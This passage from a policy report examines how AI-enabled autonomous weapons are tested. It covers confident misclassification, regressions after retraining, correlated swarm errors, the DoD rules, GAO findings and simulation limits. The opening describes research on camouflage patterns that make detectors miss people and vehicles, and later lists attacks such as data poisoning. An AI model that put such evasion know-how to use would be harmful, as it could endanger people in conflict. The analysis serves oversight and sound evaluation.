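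Researchers are already designing such patterns. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes angular patches in ordinary woodland, urban or desert colours that make several modern detectors more likely to miss a person. The patterns look like normal military camouflage, so a soldier checking the picture might see nothing odd. Because they work on more than one detector, an enemy may not need a copy of the weapon's software.

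There is less evidence from real objects. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), researchers projected their vehicle camouflage onto small 3D-printed scenes and photographed them with a phone. The detector missed the camouflaged vehicles in one set of scenes, but there were only a few samples, and laboratory projections are very different from camouflage on a muddy truck. Testers can run the same kind of search as the enemy, but if they find nothing, the enemy may still be better at searching.

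### Confident mistakes

A warning from the weapon would make many of these failures less dangerous, but a recogniser can be wrong and report high confidence. One reason is the way many of them calculate it. The model gives each possible answer a score *s*, then turns the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent:

confidence in one answer = e^*s* for that answer ÷ the sum of e^*s* over all answers

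Suppose a model trained to recognise only tanks, lorries and buses is shown a tractor. If the scores are 4 for tank, 1 for lorry and 0 for bus, it reports a tank with 94 per cent confidence. That figure only compares the tank score with the other two, so it can be high even if the object doesn't look much like a tank.

In 2021 Defense One reported Major General Daniel Simpson's description of an experimental Air Force recognition system that had learned from slanting views of a single missile. When it received nearly vertical views of several missiles from another sensor, it was correct about 25 per cent of the time but 90 per cent confident. The models of that time are now obsolete, but newer ones can still misidentify an unfamiliar vehicle instead of flagging it as unfamiliar.

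Shaya tested what happens when a recogniser's training set has a gap. The training set included radar images of all 40 vehicle types taken from 15 degrees above the horizon, but images from 60 degrees for only 30 of them. When tested at 60 degrees, the network correctly identified those 30 types 69 per cent of the time and the other ten only 9 per cent of the time. It mislabelled nearly nine in ten images of those ten types as one of the 30. A network trained without 60-degree images of any type did better on the same ten, identifying them correctly 22 per cent of the time. Shaya attributes the difference to the first network having learned to treat the steep view itself as a sign of the 30 types.

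Shaya calls these identifications "confident", but the experiment counted only which names the network gave and did not measure how sure it was. The network also could not answer "unknown". Even so, an operator would see a system that mostly worked at that angle and would have little reason to doubt it about the other ten.

Software that flags unfamiliar images may not solve this problem, because a model can often classify a flagged image correctly. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) compares four trained versions of a radar recogniser on the same 1,345 images. One version marked 48 per cent of them as outliers and another marked 92 per cent, although such models classified the images very well on average.

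### Behaviour that changes with retraining

Retraining a model can change any of its answers, including good ones, whereas a programmer who corrects one rule in an ordinary program can usually tell which functions depend on it.

Liezenga and colleagues measured a trade-off of this kind. They tested ready-made detectors on 3,316 video frames of people and vehicles, filmed at a military site in France and a test facility in Norway. Because the footage had never been public, none of the detectors could have learned from it. They then retrained the detectors on civilian drone footage and tested them again. These are the scores out of 100 for two of them:

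| Detector | View | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11 | From the air | 13.3 | 18.8 |
| | From the ground | 26.7 | 10.6 |
| RT-DETR | From the air | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| | From the ground | 29.7 | 21.9 |

The update improved the software for a drone, as intended, but made it worse for a ground vehicle. Testers who repeated only the air trials would have reported an improvement. All the air footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the difference might partly reflect the place or the weather rather than the viewpoint. Whatever the reason, the software did worse on the ground footage after retraining.

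Some future weapons may keep learning after deployment, so the results of a test would apply only to the version tested. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. It might then avoid ploughed fields too. A model can also lose skills it rarely uses, including ones it would need in an emergency.

### Many machines and their operators

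Testing one drone at a time can miss what happens when many fly together. One drone's report changes where the others go, and drones from different makers may interpret the same message differently. The Department of Defense notes that the standards now in development cover only simple tasks.

Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of eight drones has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a bus for a missile launcher. If their mistakes were independent, all eight would almost never be wrong at once. But if they run identical software and see the bus from the same direction, all eight will be wrong together about 1 per cent of the time, and a vote among them adds no protection. For the same reason, testing eight identical drones on one flight may provide little more evidence than testing one.

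The soldiers using a weapon also make the result harder to predict. Suppose a recogniser proposes targets and is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and soldiers catch four out of five mistakes. The overall error rate is 1 per cent. After months of good suggestions, the soldiers may check less carefully and catch only one in five, which raises the rate to 4 per cent without any change to the software. Patriot crews in 2003 had been taught to trust their software. Soldiers who trust a weapon too little reject good suggestions or switch the system off.

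An operational test uses real troops, so it can measure how often soldiers catch the recogniser's mistakes. But in 100 engagements this recogniser would make only about five, which is too few to tell whether the soldiers usually catch them. The trial may also last only a week, while complacency takes months to develop. These points about groups of machines and their operators follow from how such systems work, but the experiments above tested models by themselves, so they don't show how large either effect is.

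### Which difficulties are new?

Ordinary software also has far more possible inputs than anyone can test. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs. Engineers trust it anyway, because they can read its few lines of code and see that it handles all numbers the same way. But nobody can check every line of a large combat system like this, and the Department of Defense accepts that some conventional software is also nearly impossible to analyse completely. For example, the fault that disabled the Patriot at Dhahran, after it had run for longer than had been tested, was in code that people had written.

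Most of the difficulties in this section are therefore old problems that have grown worse. The Sergeant York met most of its specifications and still failed to protect troops. Enemies used decoys and jammers long before anyone painted patterns to fool a neural network. Conventional software also changes after testing, interacts badly with other systems and can misidentify an aircraft without indicating any uncertainty.

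Trained models create two testing problems that are less common in older weapons. First, a model can get the right answer for a reason unrelated to the target, as the radar network showed when it named vehicles that weren't there, and a high score doesn't reveal this. Second, it is harder to decide what to retest after a correction. Engineers who change ordinary code can often retest only the parts that the change could affect. When they retrain a model, they can't identify which behaviour stayed the same, so they have no comparable way to decide what to leave out.

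These two problems come from learning rather than autonomy. For testing purposes, the Department of Defense describes AI that follows hand-written rules as "just software." Testers of the autonomous Phalanx gun, for example, can look up its speed limits and test it with objects moving just above and below them.

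## What do current rules require of tests for autonomous weapons, and are they followed?

Pentagon rules require realistic testing of every autonomous weapon. Unless a weapon is exempt, senior officials must also approve it before development and again before fielding. Outsiders can't tell how well programmes follow these rules, because the Pentagon does not publish the approvals. The best recent evidence is a GAO survey of ten military uses of AI. It found gaps in several of them, but it was not an audit of weapons tests.

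### Which rules are binding?

The rules differ in how easily someone can change or ignore them.

| Rules | Force | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Title 10 | Law, which only Congress can change | Operational tests of major programmes before full-rate production |
| Directive 3000.09 | Policy, which the Pentagon's leaders can change and partly waive | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| Manual 5000.101 | Procedures, with exceptions that the test office can approve | Operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems |
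| The 2025 guidebooks | Advice | Developmental tests of the same systems |

Programme managers must follow the manual, but the guidebooks' advice, such as to search separately for a trained model's worst failures, is optional. The manual covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems on every acquisition route, but DOT&E reviews exceptions only for programmes on its oversight list. For most other programmes, enforcement is largely up to the services buying the weapons.

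### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, summarises the directive as setting testing requirements and requiring that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

Programmes must check the hardware and software and run realistic developmental and operational tests that include a search for unexpected behaviour. After the initial operational test, they must keep collecting data and retest the weapon when it changes, to make sure the change has not weakened a critical safety feature.

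In 2023 DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme, described the senior review as "something more" than the testing that any weapon needs. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon, including its test plans. Before fielding, the reviewers examine the test results, and the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is not one of the reviewers. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed substantially.

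Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the review, though not from testing. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they fire only at objects, not people. The imaginary anti-drone vehicle would probably qualify if it guarded a base and a soldier could stop it. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has selected, are also exempt.

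The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. The directive sets out its testing requirement separately, so a weapon must still be tested even with a waiver, but the waiver removes the step at which three senior officials would have asked to see the results.

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. The first explanation is plausible for 2019 because the exemptions cover so many weapons. It is less plausible today, because the services are buying drones designed to find targets without a radio link. After the 2023 revision, DefenseScoop (2023) repeatedly asked how the Pentagon was carrying out the reviews and got little in reply.

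### Has the Pentagon replaced the directive?

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have issued one without publishing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), so some current rules may be secret.

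The order was part of what *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) called a sweeping revision of the previous administration's limits on military AI. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that month to ask how he would limit the risks of any revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation" (Gallego, 2026). Gallego also wanted to know what the Pentagon was doing to prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies (DefenseScoop, 2026).

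Reviewing the directive every year could be an improvement. More than ten years passed between its first two versions, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that it still lacks specific test protocols for AI. But a major weapon takes about 12 years to deliver, so its programme might have to satisfy a dozen versions of the directive.

People also disagree about what the directive should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the current definitions. CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. The choice would change what has to be tested. Suppose software at a headquarters proposes 200 targets a day, an officer approves them, and drones fly to the approved coordinates. The drones are semi-autonomous at most, since a person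 chose each target, and testing them would mainly show whether they hit the right spot. If the whole chain counts as the weapon, testers also have to find out how often the software proposes a school as a target and whether an officer reviewing 200 targets a day notices the mistake.

### What Manual 5000.101 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which DOT&E issued in December 2024, contains the detailed procedures that the directive lacks. DOT&E has since announced an overhaul of its test policies, and it is unclear whether the manual is still in effect in its original form. The requirements below are from the original version.

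The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, or to generative AI. DOT&E planned to add them once test procedures had matured. This is a large gap in 2026, because developers might use reinforcement learning to teach a swarm to divide up its tasks, and many software agents that plan and carry out work are built on generative models. The general rules for operational testing still apply to such systems, but testers have no dedicated procedure. The manual does tell testers to plan for "hallucinations", a fault usually associated with generative AI.

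The overall test plan for the anti-drone vehicle with a trained recogniser must start with an assessment of the risks to the mission. It must then describe the data, the model, the measures of performance and the simulations, including those of rare or dangerous conditions. It must also include a strategy for testing the soldiers and the software together, a safety strategy and a plan for monitoring the vehicle in service. The more detailed plan for each trial must show how the test data relate to the training data and whether the model will keep learning during the trial, which would change the vehicle's behaviour while it is being tested.

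**Data.** The manual distinguishes four sets of data:

| Dataset | Purpose | Shared with the developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checks how well it is learning and tunes its settings | Yes |
| Test | Measures the trained model's abilities and limits | Yes |
| Independent test | Measures how it copes with data it has never met | No |

The independent set may not share any examples with the other three sets. Under this rule alone, a recogniser could still pass by learning the background, as Shaya's radar network did, because two pictures of the same hill taken a minute apart count as separate examples. The manual therefore also requires the independent set to include cases unlike the training data. It suggests that testers measure how similar this set is to the training data when judging whether a test was adequate, but it does not specify how different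 the two should be.

Keeping the test data secret becomes less effective each time the programme uses the data. If testers test a retrained recogniser on the same independent set, it may pass partly because of what its developers learned from earlier results. Adding new data between attempts reduces this problem, and the manual recommends expanding the set over time.

**Models.** The test plan must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. For the vehicle, the other two are

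precision = hostile drones flagged as hostile ÷ all drones flagged as hostile

recall = hostile drones flagged as hostile ÷ all hostile drones

Suppose the recogniser is right about 95 per cent of hostile drones and 95 per cent of friendly ones. Its precision depends heavily on how many of the drones it sees are hostile:

| Share of drones that are hostile | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
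| One in two | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| One in ten | 95% | 95% | 68% |
| One in 100 | 95% | 95% | 16% |

In the last row, five out of six drones that the vehicle selects as targets are friendly. A test with equal numbers of friendly and enemy drones would not reveal this, and friendly aircraft can greatly outnumber enemy missiles, as they did over Iraq in 2003. The manual requires the independent data to represent real operations, which should include a realistic mix of friendly and enemy targets. It sets no minimum score for any measure and no minimum number of trials, so a programme can meet every requirement with a test too small to reveal a rare mistake.

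Testers must then try the model inside the complete weapon. They must consider whether compressing the model to fit the vehicle's computer has changed its behaviour, because a recogniser that did well on laboratory machines may do worse once compressed. The survivability tests must include attacks on the AI. An enemy might corrupt the training data, disguise a drone so that the recogniser misses it, or query the model to find out how it works.

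To do this, testers need access to the training data and the model's technical details. The programme manager must provide that access, and the test agencies are supposed to help write it into the contract. This may be the hardest requirement to meet with commercial software, because its makers often treat these details as trade secrets.

Testers must measure how well soldiers can predict and interpret what the weapon does, including when it operates outside the conditions it was designed for. They must also measure whether soldiers notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. Testers also check the soldiers' workload, the controls and the instructions.

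One item on the list is whether "confidence" exists between the user and the system. A crew that completely trusts a bad recogniser would score well on this item, but testers can correct for that by giving the crew some false targets and counting how many it rejects.

The programme manager has to decide in advance what will trigger a new operational test after the weapon is fielded, such as a new sensor or a change in the data the weapon receives. Testers have to support monitoring of the weapon in service, for instance with automatic alerts or a way to return to an earlier version of the software. They also have to make it possible to detect in good time when incoming data have drifted from the model's training data. The manual leaves the triggers to each programme, so a manager who sets them too high can comply with the rule without ever running another trial.

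### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 prioritized speed. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the strategy set new timelines for developing AI, called for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing, and directed the Pentagon to measure new AI tools by their effect on missions. It also redefined responsible AI, the Pentagon's term for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, to require models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications.

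Those restrictions come from the companies that make the models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took action against the AI company Anthropic in early 2026, after the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. A supplier's refusal can keep an unreliable model out of a weapon, and without it, more depends on testing. A use can also be lawful even if nobody has shown that the model is good enough for it.

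The strategy could not cancel the tests that Title 10 requires, and nothing in GAO's summary indicates that it repeals the manual. But it does make the rules harder to follow, because faster updates require more retesting. If the vehicle's recogniser gets a new model every month and each round of retesting takes three weeks, testers will spend 36 weeks a year on that one component. The manual's approach is to automate as much as possible, for example by replaying old sensor recordings through each new model. Replays would catch many software errors, but they can't show how soldiers react to the new version.

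### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command that would buy and operate uncrewed weapons for all the services. He wants it to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and let troops, engineers and entrepreneurs adapt the weapons together in quick cycles (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is due to start work by 1 October 2027.

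Hegseth has said little in public about how the Autonomous Warfare Command would test what it buys. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the planning team's memo of 30 November sets deadlines for career fields, talks with Congress and nominating a commander, but Vincent mentions no deadline for testing.

Quick cycles with real users resemble what GAO recommends, but a command that both buys drones and sends them into combat would have reasons, as buyer and as user, to judge them favourably. To keep its testing independent, it would need a separate test agency, as each service has, or an arrangement to borrow one. Title 10 would still cover the expensive programmes, but often not the cheap drones that the command mainly exists to provide.

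The command needs legislation, so Congress could settle the testing arrangements. But according to the memo, the Secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act. He would then decide the arrangements himself.

### What GAO found in ten uses of AI

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon between June and August 2025, including all the armed services, and asked each about one use of AI. It wanted to know how they were applying the department's six tenets of responsible AI, which cover matters such as governance. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives these results:

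| Question | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do any of the system's requirements match the tenets? | – | 4 | – |
| Has your office identified operational risks? | 6 | 4 | – |
| Will anyone monitor the outputs continuously after deployment? | 7 | 0 | 3 |

All ten had taken some steps on governance, and nine had at least begun to set up oversight bodies. The gaps are serious because a test checks a system against its requirements. If no requirement says that a recogniser must warn its operator when its confidence is low, a tester has no agreed basis for failing one that doesn't. The manual also bases the test plan on a risk assessment, so the four offices that had identified no risks had little to base a plan on, unless someone else had identified them.

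An answer of "don't know" is weaker evidence, because a respondent in a development office might not have seen the plans for deployment. Still, under the manual, the monitoring plan should be in the test strategy well before the weapon reaches troops.

Two of the comments in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) bear directly on testing. The Air Force said its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The manual requires programme managers to obtain access to this information. The Marine Corps said the responsible AI tools weren't available on classified networks, where much weapons work happens.

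The Responsible AI Division, which is in charge of these tools, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished. The division does not run operational tests, but the manual refers testers to the division's toolkit for details on judging a system against the Pentagon's ethical principles. DOT&E, which oversees those tests, lost much of its own staff in 2025.

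GAO warned that its sample of ten AI uses can't represent the whole department. Officials knew of 378 uses in February 2026 and thought the real number was higher, so the sample covers less than 3 per cent. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. The sampled uses ranged from automatic target recognition, which is close to weapons, to software agents, so the results don't describe autonomous weapons specifically. The answers were also self-reported, and most predate the January strategy.

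GAO recommended writing a charter for the council and addressing the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both by email but gave no date for carrying them out. Neither would require anyone to check whether a particular weapon had complied with the directive or the manual.

### Bills in Congress

Three days after Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer revise those parts alone. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4697, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to propose, rank or attack targets.

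Its most important testing provision would require realistic operational tests whatever acquisition route a weapon takes and whether or not it is on the oversight list. This would cover the middle-tier programmes and small drones that DOT&E now rarely sees. The tests would have to include an enemy who adapts and realistic civilian activity. DOT&E would approve the test plans and keep a central record of failures and unintended behaviour in service. Unlike the annual reports, this record would help to identify the faults that testing misses.

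The bill would also narrow the exemption for defensive weapons. The anti-drone vehicle would need the senior review if it guarded a base in a densely populated area. An uncrewed weapon that lost communications would not be allowed to attack targets that no person had selected. Testers could check that rule quite easily by jamming the link and watching what the weapon does. Supporters of autonomous drones would object that jamming is exactly when troops need a drone to find its own targets.

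The bill is weaker than the manual on one point, because it says that testing "may" examine whether operators have enough time to reject the software's suggestions, while the manual requires tests of human interaction. The bill would also give much more work to a test office that has shrunk.

The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee. Arms Control Today reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but the panel's approval does not make them law.

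### Britain

Britain's Ministry of Defence has its own binding rules, published in November 2024 as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Each major part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for applying them. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises these officers' work on governance, risk management, training and accountability.

That makes Britain more open than the United States in one respect, because the ministry itself describes how its departments are putting the rules into practice, while in the United States that information came out only after GAO asked for it. But the ministry describes how AI is managed, not how particular weapons performed, so it is easier to find out who is responsible for a British military AI system than whether the system works. Britain also seems to have no close counterpart to DOT&E.

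## Can simulation, field use or monitoring make up for too few live trials?

Simulation, field use and monitoring can only partly make up for too few live trials. A simulator can test a weapon in battles that no range could stage, but testers need live trials to find out whether the simulator is accurate. Combat tests the weapon against real enemies, but the records are usually poor, and monitoring reveals faults only once troops have the weapon. Limits on where and when a weapon may attack reduce the harm from undiscovered faults, but the weapon could still mistake a bus for a tank within those limits.

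The Air Force has known about its shortage of test methods since at least 2023. That year a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found that the service lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI with nearly the rigour it demanded of other weapons, according to Federal News Network. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) quoted a national commission's view that "an entirely new type of T&E will be needed". *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023) reported that the committee urged the Air Force to invest in testing immediately. DOT&E was also sponsoring research, including *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Continuously Evolving* (Freeman and Kerr, 2023). The directorate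 listed first among that study's sponsors was among those abolished in 2025.

### How testers decide whether to trust a simulator

The process has three steps. In verification, engineers check that the simulator's software does what its designers intended. In validation, they check that the simulator's results match reality closely enough for the planned use. Accreditation is an official decision to accept the simulator for that use.

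Engineers would verify a simulator for the imaginary anti-drone vehicle by confirming, for example, that a simulated drone set to fly at 100 kilometres an hour covers 100 kilometres in an hour. They would validate it by flying real drones past a real vehicle and checking that the simulated radar detects drones at the same distances as the real radar. An official might then accredit the simulator for daytime tests against single drones, but not for swarms or fog.

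Testers validate each component and then the whole system, because small errors can add up. Suppose the vehicle has to detect, track, identify and hit a drone, and each step really works 90 per cent of the time. A simulator that puts each step at 95 per cent is only five points off per step, but it predicts that the vehicle will stop 81 per cent of drones when the true figure is 66 per cent.

Matching averages can also mislead testers. Suppose the vehicle makes a mistake on ten of 100 live passes, and on ten when engineers recreate the same passes in the simulator. If only one pass goes wrong in both, the simulator has done no better than chance at predicting which live passes go wrong. Testers would have to compare the passes one by one to notice this.

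### The F-35's simulated battles

The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) is the best-documented large-scale attempt to replace live trials. In the Navy briefing *Joint Simulation Environment*, Smith (2018) explained that testers could not do a significant share of the F-35's operational testing on open-air ranges. They also could no longer fly a few aircraft against a few defences and scale up the result to a whole theatre of war.

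In the JSE, pilots sit in replica cockpits inside domes and can fly against thousands of simulated aircraft, ships and missile batteries. The simulator runs the F-35's real mission software alongside models of the enemy's weapons. As of 2018, the government had designed all of it except the model of the F-35 itself, called F-35 In-a-Box. Licensing problems with that model later delayed updates.

DOT&E's entry *F-35 JSF* warned that the programme might fail to show that an earlier simulator, VSim, faithfully represented the aircraft. Gilmore (2016), then the test office's director, told senators in April 2016 that the lack of a simulator probably wouldn't delay the start of the F-35's operational test but would make the test less adequate.

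At the end of 2019, DOT&E thought the F-35 model and its simulated surroundings were both likely to meet requirements. In August 2020, the programme office decided that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35 and that testers could not use it until engineers fixed it, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2021). By October 2022, reviewers had rated 74 per cent of the component validation packages as likely to pass, and the team was concentrating on how the models worked together.

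Officials accredited the JSE "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. It still had 65 known deficiencies, some of them in its models of the F-35, the battlefield and the enemy's weapons. DOT&E reviewed the plans for working around them and judged that the tests would be adequate. AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test agency, reported that pilots completed the last of the 64 trials on 21 September. After years of validation, the trials took about three weeks. Twenty-two tested defence against cruise missiles, 11 tested defence against aircraft, and 31 tested attacks on enemy aircraft, air defences and other ground targets.

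The simulator was ready more than two years after the last open-air trial, which took place in June 2021. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) notes that the programme had delivered over 900 aircraft to American and foreign customers, more than a third of all those planned, before it reached full-rate production. A simulator that is ready only after so many aircraft have been delivered can still improve tactics and upgrades, but it can do little to improve the decision to buy those aircraft.

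DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* says the JSE simulator made an adequate test possible because it let pilots face dense enemy defences that no test range could reproduce. DOT&E had championed the simulator, so it had some interest in a good outcome, but it had also reported the simulator's faults for years. Outsiders can't check DOT&E's judgement because the results are classified.

### What open-air testing still had to supply

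The 64 simulated trials made up 42 per cent of the required missions, which implies about 150 missions in all, nearly 90 of them in real aircraft. Crews also dropped real bombs and fired real missiles, operated from ships and in extreme cold, and repaired the aircraft themselves. Testers attacked the aircraft's computer systems too. A simulated missile shot could not have replaced the last live one, which testers could not fire until the aircraft's software was corrected.

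Testers also needed real flights to validate the simulator. The Georgia Tech Research Institute developed tools for comparing flight-test data with results from the JSE, including how well the simulated F-35 combined information from its sensors. But the F-35 needed a simulator for battles that nobody could stage, so testers had no live results to compare with those simulations. They could check the simulator's parts against real flights and intelligence about enemy weapons, but they had to assume that the parts would still work together correctly in a much larger fight. Physics gives them good reasons to assume this for radar waves and missile flight.

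Validation also goes out of date when the software changes. Engineers began adding a model of the F-35's 30R08 software to the JSE in August 2024. DOT&E first expected accreditation in fiscal 2026 but now expects it in early fiscal 2027, more than two years after the work began. A drone whose recogniser changed every month would have over 20 updates in that time. A simulator for a small drone should be much quicker to validate than the JSE, but it would have to be far quicker to keep up with monthly updates.

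Sharing simulators would spread the cost. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated tools, possibly including models of enemy weapons. The Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) is moving in this direction. The Air Force and Navy now manage it jointly, and a second site in Nevada will have cockpits for both the F-35 and the F-22. But if a shared model of an enemy jammer is wrong, every programme that uses it will have the same error in its tests.

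CNAS also wants the Pentagon to revise its test safety rules, because an uncrewed aircraft can crash without endangering a pilot. This may be the more useful proposal for cheap drones, since it would let testers run more live trials instead of looking for substitutes. The rules would still need to protect people on the ground.

### Simulating what a trained model sees

A simulator for a conventional radar has to get the strength and timing of the echoes right, and engineers know which properties of the echo the software uses. They often don't know which properties of an image a trained recogniser uses, so a simulated forest might look real to a person but lack some faint texture that the model relies on, or contain a regular pattern that makes vehicles easier to find.

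Even real sensors differ enough to cause problems, as the two thermal cameras did in the drone experiment by Lenhard and colleagues. To avoid the same problems, a simulated camera would have to resemble the weapon's real camera more closely than those two resembled each other.

Eker's infrared experiment compared artificial images with real ones more directly. Training on artificial images helped the detector less than training on real ones, so the artificial images lacked something useful. Because the experiment concerned training, it doesn't show how far a simulated test would overstate or understate a weapon's performance. To measure that, testers would have to run the same recogniser on matched real and simulated scenes.

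The number of live trials also limits how much a simulator can prove. Suppose the anti-drone vehicle encounters 100,000 friendly drones in a simulator and 59 in live trials, and makes no mistakes. The simulated encounters show that mistakes are extremely rare in the simulator, but the live ones show only that the real failure rate is probably below 5 per cent. More simulated encounters alone wouldn't lower that figure. That would take more live encounters without a mistake, or a good reason to think that the simulator reproduces whatever causes mistakes.

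Simulation is much better at finding failures than at ruling them out. If the vehicle shoots at a friendly drone in one simulated sunset out of 10,000, testers can recreate that sunset on the range. If the real vehicle makes the same mistake, they have found the failure without flying thousands of live trials. If it doesn't, they have spent one evening learning that the simulator may be wrong about those conditions.

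### Trials with troops, outside the formal test

Military units often try out new equipment before or alongside its operational test. These trials provide data at little extra cost because the troops would be exercising anyway. Gilmore's 2016 testimony describes several such trials with early F-35s.

In December 2015 the Marine Corps flew eight F-35s from a temporary airfield of aluminium matting in the Californian desert. They completed 41 of 79 planned missions. Crosswinds stopped 22 of the others because they made take-offs and landings on the matting too risky. Two aircraft also suffered engine damage, probably from sucking in small stones. In early 2016 the Air Force took six aircraft to Idaho and practised launching them at short notice. Only one started up and took off as planned. On another flight there, a bomb hit the aircraft's own weapons-bay door and gouged its tail, and the unit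 then found a mistake in the loading instructions.

In another of these exercises, at Edwards Air Force Base in May 2015, a squadron flew 20 of 22 planned missions. This score was better but less informative. The flights did not require the aircraft's mission systems, such as its combat sensors, so the crews left faults in those systems unrepaired. Anyone who saw only the total would have thought the aircraft was nearly ready.

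Exercises like these are best at revealing problems nobody thought to test for, such as stones on a desert runway. They are worse at measuring how often a weapon succeeds, because the unit chooses the missions and may avoid whatever doesn't work yet.

### Ukraine and combat as a test

Combat has the most realistic conditions. In Ukraine, drones face real jammers and an enemy who changes tactics when a weapon starts to succeed, whereas American ranges have too few jammers and realistic opponents. CNAS cites reports that basic autonomy guides some drones in Ukraine. Crews can tell a manufacturer within days that a drone loses its target over snow and try a new version soon afterwards, much faster than annual range trials allow.

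The weak point of field use as evidence is its records, which can miss many outcomes. Suppose a unit launches 1,000 drones that find their own targets in the last stage of flight. Video shows 250 hits and 50 misses, and the other 700 disappear after their links fail. The success rate is 83 per cent among the 300 drones with known results, but across all 1,000 it could be anywhere from 25 to 95 per cent, depending on how many of the missing drones hit their targets. The missing drones probably performed differently from the rest, because the jamming that cut their links may also have affected their navigation.

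The reasons for failure are often missing too. A drone that hits a tree may have mistaken it for a vehicle, lost power or been badly launched, and the crash destroys most of the evidence. Hitting a tank can also be a recognition failure if the tank had already been destroyed.

Incentives make the record more selective. Ukraine gives drone units points for strikes they can confirm on video, and units can spend the points on new equipment. They therefore have much more reason to document a hit than a drone that flew into a field. Manufacturers also have an interest in publishing their best footage. Neither the units nor the manufacturers have much incentive to report an attack on a civilian car, even if a recording exists.

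Results from Ukraine may not apply elsewhere. Target-recognition software that works over Ukrainian farmland might fail in a city or at sea, and a drone that copes with this year's Russian jammers may not cope with next year's. American testers would also need to know which software version each drone carried, and that is difficult to establish if crews modify drones at the front.

Combat data can still be very good if somebody collects all of it. Because the Defense Science Board knew about all 11 Patriot engagements in 2003, it could say that two were mistakes. In 1991, data recorders on Israeli Patriots revealed the clock fault two weeks before the attack on Dhahran.

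Using combat as the first realistic test also means soldiers and civilians suffer the early failures. A country under attack may reasonably accept that if its only alternative is no drone at all. A country at peace has a much weaker case for accepting it, because it has time to test the drones on a range first, even if a few are lost.

### Monitoring a weapon in service

Monitoring a learning-enabled weapon should start with a log of the sensor data, the software version, the model's output, the operator's actions and, if it can be determined, what the target was. DOT&E said in March 2026 that it would work with industry to build diagnostics into software and would use data from early operational use in its evaluations.

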